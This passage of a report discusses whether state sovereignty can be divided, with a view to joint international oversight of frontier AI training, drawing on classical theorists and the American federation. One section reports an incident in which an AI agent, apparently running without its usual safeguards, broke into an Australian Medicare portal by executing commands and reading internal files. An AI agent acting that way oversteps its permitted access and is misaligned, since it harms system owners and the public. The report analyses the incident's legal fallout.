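# Can State Sovereignty Be Divided? Shared Oversight of Advanced AI Development

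## Sovereignty and the rights a state holds over AI training

Sovereignty is supreme legal authority within a territory, together with independence from any outside authority. Internally, no body stands above the state, whatever powers it leaves to provinces, courts or companies; externally, no other state may give it orders. Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who gave the idea its classical form, held that dividing this authority destroys it, and scholars still argue over whether sovereignty is one "chunk" or a "basket" of separable rights. The dispute now has practical relevance because several proposals would have groups of states jointly oversee the training of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each would transfer elsewhere some authority that one state now holds alone.

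The usual legal statement of the external side of sovereignty comes from the 1928 Island of Palmas award, which settled a dispute over a small island between the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. The United States claimed the island as part of what Spain had ceded to it in 1898, while the Netherlands claimed it because Dutch authorities had governed it. The arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, found for the Netherlands. He wrote that sovereignty between states "signifies independence", and that independence over a part of the globe is the right to exercise the functions of a state there to the exclusion of every other state. Lawyers often quote that passage, but less often quote his later point that this exclusive right brings a duty to protect the rights of other states within the territory. In 1941, another arbitral tribunal applied a similar idea to cross-border harm when it held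 Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged land in Washington State.

Jurisdiction is the legal power to make rules (prescribe), judge cases (adjudicate) and enforce the outcome. A state may often make rules for conduct abroad, for instance when the conduct has effects at home or the person acting is its national, and its courts may hear cases about such conduct. But it can mostly enforce those rules only on its own territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the Lotus case (1927) that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless international custom or a treaty permits it. French police therefore cannot arrest a man in Geneva for breaking French law, even if that law clearly applies to him.

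### Why a training run has a location

A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer passes a vast quantity of text and other data through a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output. Engineers call this processing "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier run needs so many that it occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more, for weeks or months. The finished weights are stored as a file, which anyone with access can copy.

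The training run itself is much harder to move. Its chips fill buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, its engineers work at known addresses, and the company that employs them exists under some state's law. Developers can spread one run over several data centres, but each is in some state's jurisdiction. The state that has the site, the staff and the company can pass a law about the run and send officials to enforce it in person. Other states cannot, although a model that malfunctions or is obtained by people who misuse it may hurt their people just as badly.

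Anthropic, an American developer, released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within 72 hours the US government issued an export-control order requiring it to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026). Anthropic knows roughly where its users are but not their nationalities. According to Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, it could therefore comply only by shutting both models off for everyone, and researchers and clinicians in Australia lost access without warning. The order concerned finished models, and some experts doubt that export law covers remote access at all, but the US government was the only one with a say in the decision.

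### The Medicare portal

Later that month, technology governed by another state affected Australia in a different way. The fullest account is *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, drew from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent belonging to the American developer OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. This one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up aggregate figures from the country's public health insurer.

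There the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". He also described the agent's contact with the other institute as entirely normal, which seems inconsistent with the later timeline. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

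OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. The company informed the Australian government on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the intrusion, in an email sent at 2.42am to an address where members of the public report security flaws. It attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian government added to the delay, as staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the matter public on 24 September.

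Australian law might have covered the case. Unauthorised access to restricted data is a federal offence, and the Criminal Code extends its computer offences to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. But Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, pointed out that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company was at fault for something it may neither have directed nor foreseen. The Australian Federal Police later said that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

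Australia's power to enforce was weaker still. Its officials could not enter OpenAI's premises in San Francisco, read its logs or stop its evaluations. Their own systems had not detected the intrusion, so they depended on the company to tell them about it. Albanese conveyed his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A rule about products on the Australian market would not have helped either, because OpenAI was still testing the agent internally and had not offered it to anyone in Australia.

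The Australian government has since tried to strengthen its position. Its earlier policy, set out in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, left AI harms to existing regulators, with an AI Safety Institute to monitor, test and advise. In late 2026, Information Age reported, ministers announced a dedicated regulator that could penalise developers for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents "rapidly". The review behind the announcement also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm. The bill is due in 2027.

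Such laws have most force where a company has something to lose in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in planned data centres that would be among the country's biggest and still need government clearance, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The government also wants developers to train at least some of their models in Australia, because it expects this to give it more "access and influence".

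### Does unauthorised access breach sovereignty?

If a foreign intelligence service had done what the agent did, lawyers would disagree about whether it had breached Australia's sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts states' positions into three camps. France and the African Union, whose common position represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is a violation. Most Western states also require physical damage, loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert restatement of the law produced under the auspices of a NATO-accredited centre, uses the same test. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention, while the United States has avoided taking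 a clear position.

The Medicare intrusion would clearly violate Australia's sovereignty under the French and African view. Australia would struggle to make its case under the effects test, because there was no reported damage and it would have to argue that publishing health statistics is an inherently governmental function. It would have no claim under the British view, because nobody was trying to force its government to do anything.

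But these positions concern access by states. A private company's conduct does not count as its home state's conduct unless officials directed or controlled it, and nothing in the published accounts of the Medicare incident suggests that they did. Australia could instead rely on the duty in Huber's award and ask whether the United States took reasonable care over what its companies do from its territory. Any answer would be a guess because there is no settled standard of care for AI developers.

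Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University, worries about the opposite case, in which one state breaks into the infrastructure where another trains its models. Copying a model's weights leaves the original working, so it does no harm under a test of visible effects, and corrupted training data may do nothing noticeable for years. Britain and the United States have kept the legal threshold high or vague to give their intelligence services room to act, which now leaves their own models without clear protection. Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African view. He may be right, though much of his evidence comes from declarations by states that are more often targets than intruders. He concedes that custom does not form by majority vote. Custom also requires the practice of the states most affected, and some of the most capable intruders have not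 accepted the rule.

The dispute matters for joint oversight because an inspector who reads a developer's files does much the same thing as an intruder, but the host state's consent makes the inspection lawful. An inspection plan therefore has to specify who gives that consent, how long it lasts, and whether they can withdraw it.

### Eight rights over training

"Authority over training" is too coarse a phrase for comparing plans, because a plan can move one right and leave the rest where they were. At least eight are worth keeping apart:

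1. To set rules. A legislature requires developers to report within 72 hours any outside system that their agents have broken into.
2. To license. No run above a stated amount of compute may begin without a permit.
3. To inspect. Officials enter the data centre, question the engineers and test the half-trained model.
4. To halt. An official orders the developer to stop a run that is already under way.
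5. To punish. A court fines a company that kept a run secret.
6. To hold the chips or the model weights. A public body owns the machines, or keeps the finished weights in its own custody, and the developer has to ask for them.
7. To act against a defaulting state. Governments cut off chip exports to a country that shelters a forbidden run.
8. To have the last word. A ministry and an international agency disagree over whether the agency may order a halt, and one particular court or parliament settles it.

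A state makes rules and grants licences under its power to prescribe, and it inspects and halts training under its power to enforce. Punishment requires a court and then someone to collect the fine. Custody of the chips differs from these powers because it is physical possession, and whoever has the chips can stop a training run by switching them off, with or without legal authority. Measures against a state that breaks its obligations operate between governments and may never affect a developer directly. The right to the last word governs all the other rights, because whoever holds it decides who may use them and whether a delegate has exceeded its authority.

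A sovereign state holds the domestic rights on this list over any training run in its territory, even if its legislature has never used them. A state without a licensing law has chosen not to license and can still pass one. It has far fewer rights over a run abroad, where it can make rules but can punish a company only if the company has staff or assets within reach. Australia was in roughly this position in June 2026.

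### Delegation, transfer and pooling

States can transfer rights in several ways, as the right to halt a training run illustrates. Suppose five states set up a joint agency and one of them, State A, hosts a frontier training run.

Delegation means that A lets the agency exercise a right that A still holds and can take back. For example, A's parliament passes an act that makes the agency's halt orders binding on developers in A. The national ministry can still order halts of its own, and parliament can repeal the act, after which the agency's orders would no longer be legally binding in A. The repeal would take legal effect even if it broke a promise to the other four states.

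Under a transfer, state A gives up the right to halt training runs, and only the agency may halt a run in A. A's ministry cannot restart a run that the agency has stopped, and a vote in A's parliament does not change either rule. A needs the agreement of others to recover the right.

Pooling means A exercises the right jointly with the other states, usually by a vote that can bind the states that lose it. If three votes out of five are enough, a training run on A's territory can be halted even if A votes against it. A can also help stop a run in a neighbouring state, which it could not do before.

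Pooling a right over AI training determines who decides how to use it, but not whether a state can withdraw. If the treaty allows withdrawal on a year's notice, the state can recover its right, though probably too late to affect the training run that caused the dispute. If withdrawal requires the other members' consent, the state has both pooled the right and transferred it. Much also depends on who decides the limits of an agency's mandate, because an agency that decides this for itself can expand its delegated powers until the delegation is hard to distinguish from a transfer.

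The legal text can overstate or understate a state's control over AI training. If state A delegated the right to halt training to an agency and over the next ten years let its own inspectors go, it could still revoke the delegation, but it would have nobody competent to exercise the right. If A instead transferred the right outright, but only A's police could force their way into the data centre, the agency could enforce the right only while the police cooperated.

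### "AI sovereignty" as national capacity

In current policy debate, "AI sovereignty" usually refers to what a country is able to do, rather than what it has the legal authority to decide. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, define it as a range of strategies for increasing a country's capacity to make independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. Kurosaki likewise treats it as the capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems free from foreign dependence or manipulation, and cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026. A country can have legal sovereignty without much of this capacity, or the reverse. Australia, for example, is fully sovereign but could not keep two American models running, while a large developer can train a frontier model but has no sovereign authority.

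Even careful writers confuse a state's authority to set rules with the means to make them effective. Hyland-Wood and colleagues list four things that a sovereign AI strategy requires: data stored at home under national law, data centres under national control, models that do not depend on a foreign provider, and "policy sovereignty", a country's ability to set its own rules. Australia already has the authority, and most of the items on the list would supply the means it lacks.

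Governments that want their own data centres and models have reasons to resist sharing authority over them. They want to stop depending on decisions made abroad, and joint oversight would make them depend on such decisions again. A state could spend billions on a national computing centre and then lose a vote on whether to use it. The Strategist argues that if a government must negotiate with other governments for access to a capability, that capability is "contingent" and therefore not sovereign. The argument is about access to American models, but it would apply equally to a pooled right to halt training. Governments also have reason to worry about inspection, because foreign inspectors might see the weights and data that states have begun to treat as security assets.

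This reasoning is weaker than it looks for most countries. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can be independent across the whole chain, from minerals and chips to data and models. A government that will depend on foreign developers in any case gives up little by sharing a right to halt training runs it does not host, and it gains a say that Australia did not have. The United States and China, which dominate the development of AI, would be giving up authority they can use. In return, they would get a say over each other's runs.

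## The classical case that sovereignty cannot be divided

The French lawyer Jean Bodin (1576), Thomas Hobbes (1651), Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1762) and the English jurist John Austin (1832) made the classical case against dividing sovereignty. They defended three theses, though later readers often credit them with only one. The first is that divided sovereignty is a contradiction. The second is that a state can divide its sovereignty but will probably fall into civil war if it does. The third is that nobody has the right to divide it, whether or not the result would last. An argument for one of these gives little support to the others. If division causes civil war, it must be possible, and the collapse of a divided state would not show that the division was illegitimate, since legitimate constitutions can also collapse.

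### Bodin and the power to make law

Bodin wrote during the French Wars of Religion, when some writers argued that the Estates, the assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, stood above the king. His first argument is that a grant of power either leaves sovereignty where it was or transfers all of it. Bodin defines sovereignty as absolute and perpetual power. He argues that officers who seem to have it, such as a regent or the Roman dictator, hold someone else's power on loan and become subjects again when their term ends or their master recalls them. When King John of France came home from captivity in England, he ratified everything his son had done as regent, because the authority had been John's throughout. But if a people gives a man absolute power for life, without conditions and not as an office, Bodin holds that he becomes sovereign and the people no longer is.

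The Dutch jurist Grotius, in *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), accepted only part of Bodin's view. He agreed that a ruler whom the people can dismiss at any moment is not sovereign. But he thought the Roman dictator was sovereign for as long as his term lasted, because a power should be classified by what its holder can do with it, and a time limit does not change that. Bodin's scheme has no room for a right that a state grants for ten years and cannot revoke early, which is more than a delegation but less than a permanent transfer.

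Bodin still has to explain why a people could not give away one right permanently and keep the rest. His explanation comes from his list of the marks of sovereignty, the rights by which one recognises a sovereign:

1. The first mark is the power to make law for everyone without the consent of a superior, an equal or an inferior.
2. That power contains all the other marks. Whoever can command or forbid anything can declare war, appoint the great officers, hear the last appeal, pardon, tax and coin money, or stop others from doing so.
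3. Suppose that the nobles make the laws, the people appoint officials, and a king to whom everyone owes allegiance judges the final appeals. The nobles could forbid anyone to swear that allegiance, and the king could forbid anyone to obey the nobles.
4. So they must fight until one of them has final authority over everything.

Such a constitution, Bodin concludes, could never exist "or even be clearly imagined".

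The third step works only if the nobles may legislate on any subject. If they may make laws only about land and inheritance, their order against allegiance is not a law, and nobody has to obey it. Bodin has assumed that somebody in every state holds unlimited power to make law, which is most of what he needed to prove. He shows only that two bodies cannot both be supreme over the same matter, but each might be supreme over a different one.

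Bodin's own text is less strict than his conclusion that sovereignty cannot be divided. He holds that no king in the world may tax at will, and that the French king cannot alter the law of succession, yet he calls the king's power absolute. He also remarks that a prince who can legislate only with the consent of an equal "shares his sovereignty". Straight after declaring a divided state unimaginable, he writes that the king of Denmark has had to share sovereign power with his nobility, and that the country has had no secure peace since. He adds Sweden, where the king distrusts his nobles so much that he employs a German as chancellor. These examples may be evidence that division is dangerous, but not that it is impossible. Modern editors who introduce an extract from *Six Books of the Commonwealth* call his conclusion "erroneous".

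Grotius saw the gap, although he too began by calling sovereignty a unity, undivided in itself. He argued that a people choosing a king may keep certain powers and give him the others outright, and that each then holds its share by full right. He answered the objection that a state with two heads is inconvenient by saying that no form of government is free of inconvenience, and that who holds a right depends on the will of those who created it, not on what an observer thinks would work best.

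A better argument for impossibility starts from disputes. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, considers the opinion that the sovereign must obey the civil law. If so, someone has to judge whether he has broken it, and that judge, who can punish him, is a new sovereign. If the law binds the judge as well, a third person must judge the second, and so on without end. Disputes can be settled only if the chain stops, and the last judge is then sovereign. The same reasoning applies to a divided state. Suppose the nobles control land and the king controls war, and the king taxes land to pay for a war. Whoever decides which of them has authority over the tax seems to be above both.

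Hobbes's regress proves that every dispute needs a final judge if the law is to settle it, but not that the same judge must be final in every dispute, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. A judge who decides where one power ends and another begins is not obviously sovereign either. A court that decides whether the king or the nobles may tax land has an important power, but it may have no army, no money and no right to act until somebody brings it a case. As a practical matter, though, Hobbes is right that a state that divides its powers needs somebody to have the final say on where the division lies, or must hope that no serious dispute arises over it.

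### Austin's commander and Hart's rule

John Austin turned this reasoning into a definition of law. He taught that law is the command of a sovereign, the person or body whom most people habitually obey and who habitually obeys nobody. A person or body with a legal superior is therefore not sovereign. Austin adds in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* that a sovereign's power "is incapable of legal limitation".

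Lawyers of his time called the German states inside the Holy Roman Empire "half sovereign". Austin thought the phrase made no sense and offered three descriptions, one of which, he believed, would fit any such state:

- The state uses its powers entirely at another government's bidding. Its sovereignty is then only a name.
- The other government acts within the state by the state's own permission. The state is then fully sovereign. Frederick the Great owed formal allegiance to the Empire as elector of Brandenburg, but "being in a habit of thrashing its armies" he was not in the habit of obeying it.
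- Neither is quite true. Austin supposes an elector of Bavaria who governs with little interference, but who could not abolish appeals from Bavaria to the imperial courts without considerable danger. The elector and the imperial government are then jointly sovereign in Bavaria.

The Bavarian case weakens Austin's position more than he seems to notice. The imperial courts hear the appeals, the elector does nearly everything else, and neither can safely change this arrangement alone. Most people would call that divided sovereignty, but Austin calls it one sovereign with two members, and he allows such members to share their powers in any number of ways. Bavaria is governed the same way under either description. His doctrine is therefore compatible with pooling almost any right, so long as everyone agrees to call the parties together "the sovereign".

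He treated the United States the same way. In his view, Congress and the president were not sovereign because their powers were delegated, and no single state was sovereign because each had given up some of its powers. Sovereignty lay with the citizens of all the states as one body, which could enlarge, reduce or revoke the federal government's powers by whatever majority the federal compact required. Federal and state courts could refuse to apply a law that exceeded its maker's powers.

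Austin's answer is ingenious, but it fits the United States poorly. The nearest thing to the sovereign body he describes is the states acting through the amendment procedure, under which three quarters of them must ratify a change to the Constitution. But the Constitution forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so a sovereign that is supposed to have no legal limits has one. The states have also ratified only 27 amendments in more than two centuries, and Americans can hardly be in the habit of obeying a body that acts so rarely.

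The standard reply to Austin came from H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagined a king, Rex, whom everyone has obeyed for years. Rex dies and his eldest son succeeds him. Nobody has had time to form a habit of obeying the son, so habit cannot explain why his first order is already law. The explanation is that people accept a rule that the last king's eldest son makes the law. Hart called the rule by which officials recognise valid law the "rule of recognition". It exists because judges and other officials follow it and criticise those who do not, even if nobody ever commanded it.

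A rule of this kind may identify a single lawgiver, or it may assign some subjects to one legislature and the rest to another, with a court to settle the boundary. Hart also noticed that Austin's popular sovereign, the electorate, cannot exist without rules about who may vote and how to count the votes. Those rules must come before the sovereign, so the sovereign cannot be the source of every rule.

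Hart's argument defeats the claim that divided sovereignty is a contradiction. Hobbes's chain of judges must stop somewhere, but it can stop at a shared practice rather than a person. But the practice holds only while officials share it. If half the judges and ministers in a country begin to follow a different rule, no higher authority can correct them. The classical writers are harder to dismiss on the political and historical questions of how likely such a split is and what happens after it.

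### Which rights need one another

Hobbes's best-known argument that sovereignty cannot be divided, in chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, starts from the purpose of the state. People set up a state to protect them from one another and from foreigners, and each of the sovereign's main rights serves this purpose only with the help of the others. If he gives away the militia, meaning the armed forces, he keeps the courts in vain, because nobody will carry out their judgments. If he gives away the power to raise money, the militia is useless, because he cannot pay it. If he gives up control over what people may teach, preachers will frighten his subjects into rebellion. A sovereign who loses any one of these rights therefore loses the use of the rest, and the state can no longer protect its people.

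The argument is about causes and effects, so it allows exceptions. Hobbes says a sovereign may transfer the power to coin money, the control of orphaned heirs and their estates, the right to buy before other customers in markets, and any other privilege that rests on statute, and still protect his subjects. For Hobbes, then, a right is essential if the state could not protect people without it. After this concession, asking which rights are essential is more useful than asking whether sovereignty can be divided. The two most famous defenders of indivisibility disagree about which rights those are.

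| Right | Bodin | Hobbes |
|---|---|---|
| Making law | The mark that contains all others | Essential |
| War and peace | A mark of sovereignty | Essential |
| Judging | Only the last appeal is a mark; subjects may hold lesser jurisdiction | Essential, though the sovereign may appoint the judges |
| Taxing | Part of making law, but a state can exist without taxes | Essential |
| Coining money | Never to be granted to a subject | May be transferred |
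| Controlling doctrine | Not among his marks | Essential |

Bodin thought that nothing mattered more to a country, after its laws, than the value of its coins, and he cited the edict by which Francis I cancelled the minting rights of French bishops and counts. Hobbes thought a sovereign could give up coinage, and the euro supports his view, since some twenty European states share it and still defend themselves and police their streets. But he also thought that licensing books was as necessary as commanding an army, and many states have long since stopped doing it. Both men's lists of essential powers partly describe what a king needed in a century of religious war. Any modern list, such as the one Germany's Constitutional Court has drawn up for the European Union, may also partly reflect the needs of its time.

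The argument is also challenged by England's separation of two rights that Hobbes thought inseparable, within forty years of *Leviathan*. Under the settlement of 1689, the king kept command of the army, but he could not maintain one in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and Parliament controlled the money to pay it. By Hobbes's reasoning, each side should have been left with something useless. Instead they bargained, because a king who wanted soldiers had to ask Parliament for them regularly, and a Parliament that wanted a war had to let the king's generals fight it. Mutual dependence gives the holders of divided rights a reason to cooperate, but it does not guarantee that they will. Charles I and Parliament depended on each other in much the same way in 1642, and they went to war over who commanded the militia.

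A follower of Hobbes could reply that after 1689 the Crown, Lords and Commons made up a single sovereign, which is how Austin described them. But Hobbes himself had ruled this out, writing that a mixed monarchy is "not one independent Commonwealth, but three independent factions" and comparing it to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side. Either the three bodies count as one sovereign, and power can be shared without dividing sovereignty, or they count as three, and a state with three sovereigns has lasted for more than three centuries.

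Hobbes thought the English Civil War would never have happened without a widespread belief that the powers of government were already divided between the king and the two Houses of Parliament. This claim about the effect of a belief is more plausible than his claim that divided powers destroy each other, because people fight more readily when both sides think the law supports them.

Hobbes argues that a sovereign cannot legally lose an essential right by accident. If a king's words seem to grant one away but he has not plainly renounced the crown, the grant is void. Yet in his chapter on what weakens a state, Hobbes warns kings not to rely on this. Many give up a power expecting to take it back when they need it. By then, taking it back looks like an injustice, which moves their subjects to rebel, and foreign rulers gladly help them. The Pope supported Thomas Becket against Henry II over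 the liberties of the Church, and the French supported the barons against King John. So a state may keep the legal right to recall a power but provoke a crisis by using it.

Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist, made the most careful version of the claim that divided sovereignty is unstable. In 1667, writing under the name of an invented Italian traveller, he tried to classify the Holy Roman Empire. Its princes made laws, kept armies and formed alliances with foreign powers, which subjects of a kingdom could not do. They also answered in some matters to the emperor and to imperial courts, which members of a mere league would not. Pufendorf concluded that the Empire was an irregular body, comparable to a monster, and expected it to slide further towards a league. He accepted that divided sovereignty exists, which a strict reader of Bodin could not, but objected that it works badly. Much of the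 Empire's history supports this objection, since its members, Frederick among them, repeatedly fought one another. But the Empire also lasted until 1806, nearly 140 years after Pufendorf wrote, and ended under pressure from Napoleon.

### Division as a wrong

Rousseau's argument does not depend on whether divided states last. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, reasons as follows:

1. Sovereignty is the exercise of the general will, the will of a whole people directed at its common good.
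2. Any will is either that of the whole people or that of only a part of it.
3. Only the will of the whole makes law. The will of a part makes a decree at most.
4. Therefore no part of the people, and no official, can hold a piece of sovereignty.

Other theorists had split sovereignty into taxation, justice, war and so on. Rousseau thought they had mistaken acts that come from sovereignty for parts of it. A declaration of war, for example, applies the law to a particular situation but is not itself a law, and somebody other than the sovereign can make it. He likened his opponents to the jugglers of Japan, who were said to cut up a child, throw the pieces into the air and bring the child down whole.

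Rousseau's doctrine is much more permissive than its title, "That Sovereignty Is Indivisible", suggests. He writes that "the power indeed may be transmitted, but not the will." A people that keeps lawmaking to itself can give control of the courts, the treasury and the army to whomever it likes, even though Hobbes held that the sovereign must never give up military command. The doctrine risks being empty, because whenever a right turns out to be separable, Rousseau can say that it was never part of sovereignty, and then no constitution could count as evidence against him.

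Rousseau argues that a people may declare that it wants what a ruler wants today, but cannot promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. A people cannot bind its will in advance, and one that simply promises to obey stops being a people. In this report's terms, delegation is legitimate as long as the people remain free to object, but transfer never is. Pooling would fail too, because a majority across several peoples does not express the general will of any one of them unless they have merged into a single people.

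Taken strictly, the rule forbids too much, including any bill of rights that a simple majority cannot repeal and most treaties that still bind a country after it changes its mind. Bodin, who had little wish to restrain kings, made a distinction that Rousseau misses. He held that a prince cannot be subject to his own laws but must keep his agreements with his subjects and with other princes, and that even a prince who pays tribute to another remains sovereign. On this view, a promise to outsiders limits what a sovereign may rightly do without making anyone else sovereign over him.

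Grotius's principle suggests a further reply. If the people decide, by a general law, to give a right away for good, it is hard to see whom they have wronged. Rousseau would say they have wronged their grandchildren, who had no part in the decision and have to live under it. That is a fair objection, but it is a reason to include a way out, which a constitution that divides power can do.

Bodin and Hobbes also condemned division on moral grounds, but these arguments are weaker. Bodin called it treason to describe France as a mixture of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy, because that made subjects the equals of their king. This assumes that the king alone was sovereign, which the people he accused were disputing. Hobbes held that a sovereign who transfers an essential right breaches his duty, because he gives up a means of keeping the peace. That argument depends on the prediction that peace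 will fail without the right, so if a state can give up the right and still keep the peace, Hobbes has no remaining ground for calling the transfer wrong.

### The American federation as a test

The American Constitution of 1787 was a deliberate attempt to divide sovereignty, which the classical writers had warned against. James Madison defended it in Federalist No. 39, one of a series of essays written to persuade New York to ratify it. Critics complained that it would merge the states into one, and Madison answered that it was neither wholly national nor wholly federal. The people would elect the House of Representatives, and the states would be represented equally in the Senate. Congress would make laws that bound individuals directly, but only on listed subjects, and the states would keep "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over everything else.

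Madison recognized that someone had to settle disputes over the boundary between federal and state power. A tribunal set up under the federal government would do so, and without one, he wrote, the parties would resort to force. He did not think this undermined the division of sovereignty, as long as the tribunal was impartial. Later in life he added that the Constitution had plainly given supreme power partly to the union and partly to the states. If sovereignty could be divided at all, he argued, the division was valid as long as the proper authority had made it, and a majority of the people in each state had done so.

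John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator who had recently been vice president, made the opposing case in 1833. He told the Senate that sovereignty is indivisible, and that one might as well speak of half a triangle as of half a sovereignty. His speech is one of the purest statements of what the political scientists Fowler and Bunck later called the chunk theory. Like Bodin, Calhoun separated sovereignty from the exercise of its powers, so a sovereign could delegate powers to any number of agents and remain entirely sovereign. He argued that each state had done this, which made the federal government the states' agent, and that each state could judge for itself whether the agent had gone too far. South Carolina had acted on this view in November 1832, when it declared two federal tariffs void within its borders and forbade appeals to the Supreme Court on the matter. A lower tariff and a threat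 of force ended the crisis.

Austin had published his lectures a year before Calhoun's speech. He too held that sovereignty was indivisible and that the federal government was merely an agent. But he placed sovereignty in the people of all the states together, so no single state could nullify a federal law. Abraham Lincoln, in his message to Congress in July 1861, defined a sovereignty as a political community without a political superior, and concluded that no state except Texas had ever been one. All three men had much the same idea of sovereignty but disagreed about who held it. The doctrine of indivisibility did not settle that question, but it implied that the losing side had no sovereignty at all, which made a compromise harder to accept.

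The Civil War began in 1861 and killed more than 600,000 soldiers. It fits Bodin's prediction that rival claims to final authority would lead to war. Madison's tribunal, the Supreme Court, had already tried to settle the main issue in the Dred Scott case of 1857, when it held that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories. The Republicans did not accept the ruling as final, and won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the territories. Dividing power also made secession easier, since each Southern state already had a government, a treasury and a militia.

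Other facts count against blaming the Civil War on the division of powers. The states that seceded did so to protect slavery. South Carolina's declaration of its reasons is explicit about this, and even complains that Northern states had used their powers to obstruct the return of people who had escaped. Undivided sovereignty does not prevent civil war either. Bodin named France as a monarchy with no superior during its religious wars of 1562 to 1598. The strongest evidence is that powers remained divided after the American war ended in 1865, and no second war followed. Constitutional amendments moved some authority to the federal government, but the states kept their own legislatures, criminal law, courts, taxes and police. They lost the claim that a state could take its powers back by itself. The Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* (1869) that a state could leave only through revolution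 or with the consent of the other states.

The American record refutes Hobbes's claim that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". Divided powers have coexisted in the United States for well over two centuries, interrupted only by the Civil War. The record is consistent with a more modest claim, that a union is in danger if its members have never agreed whether one of them may leave and who decides. The Constitution did not mention secession, and for seventy years each side could believe what suited it. One war is too little evidence to judge how great that danger usually is, and other federations have had milder histories. Canada and Australia federated without fighting. Bodin had described the Swiss and their allies as more than twenty separate sovereign states because no common body could make law for all of them. The Swiss created such a body in 1848, after a civil war that lasted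 less than a month and killed about a hundred people. Their constitution still describes the cantons as sovereign, except where it limits their sovereignty.

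## Chunk and basket theories of sovereignty

Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisations, distinguished two modern views of sovereignty, comparing it to a chunk on one and a basket on the other. A canton that is sovereign except where a federal constitution limits its sovereignty is a contradiction on the chunk view but quite ordinary on the basket view. Fowler and Bunck, two other American political scientists, took up his distinction in a chapter for a 1994 volume in his honour and then in a book, *Law, Power, and the Sovereign State* (1995). The book follows the tension between the two views through the history of disputes over sovereignty and favours the basket view.

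The chunk theory treats sovereignty as a single whole, so a state has either all the privileges of sovereignty or none of them. Alan James, a British scholar of international relations, argued that a state is either sovereign or not, and cannot be, say, 57 per cent sovereign. It follows that all sovereign states are equal in law. Nauru, a Pacific republic of eight square miles that had about 8,400 people in the 1990s, has the same status as the United States. Chunk theorists accept that some states have far more obligations than others. They compare states to the citizens of a republic, who have the same legal standing even if one has signed a long lease and another owes nobody anything. A sovereign state keeps the authority to make agreements, however much it signs away.

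On the basket theory, a state holds a collection of rights and duties that differs from its neighbour's and changes over time. Somalia in the early 1990s had famine and no working government, and a chunk theorist has to decide whether it was still sovereign. Fowler and Bunck's *What constitutes the sovereign state?* (1996) describes how a basket theorist could instead say that Somalia kept its sovereign status but had a smaller basket of rights than most of its peers. Some earlier lawyers, including Hans Blix, also held this view.

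Fowler and Bunck first looked for a test of sovereignty that real states pass. They tried supremacy at home, actual independence from outsiders, and legal independence that other states recognise, but found accepted states that failed each test. They concluded that a state is sovereign if other states generally agree that it is, and that this status does not bring every state the same rights.

### Six ways of losing a right

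As evidence, they catalogue legal and political arrangements that limit states. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, a long review of their book and two others, sets out the six kinds they identified.

| Arrangement | Example | What the state lost |
|---|---|---|
| International court rulings | In 1960 the International Court of Justice upheld Portugal's right to move civilians and goods, but not troops, across India to its enclaves | Full control over who crosses its land |
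| Leases of territory | China leased land to European powers in the nineteenth century | Government of the leased land |
| Servitudes, which are limited rights over another state's land | The Dutch government ran a mine on German territory in the early twentieth century | Exclusive control of one site |
| Occupation and dictated terms | The Platt Amendment of 1901 let the United States intervene in Cuba | Freedom from foreign intervention |
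| Minority treaties | Western powers made East European states promise to protect religious and ethnic minorities | Sole authority over how it treats its own people |
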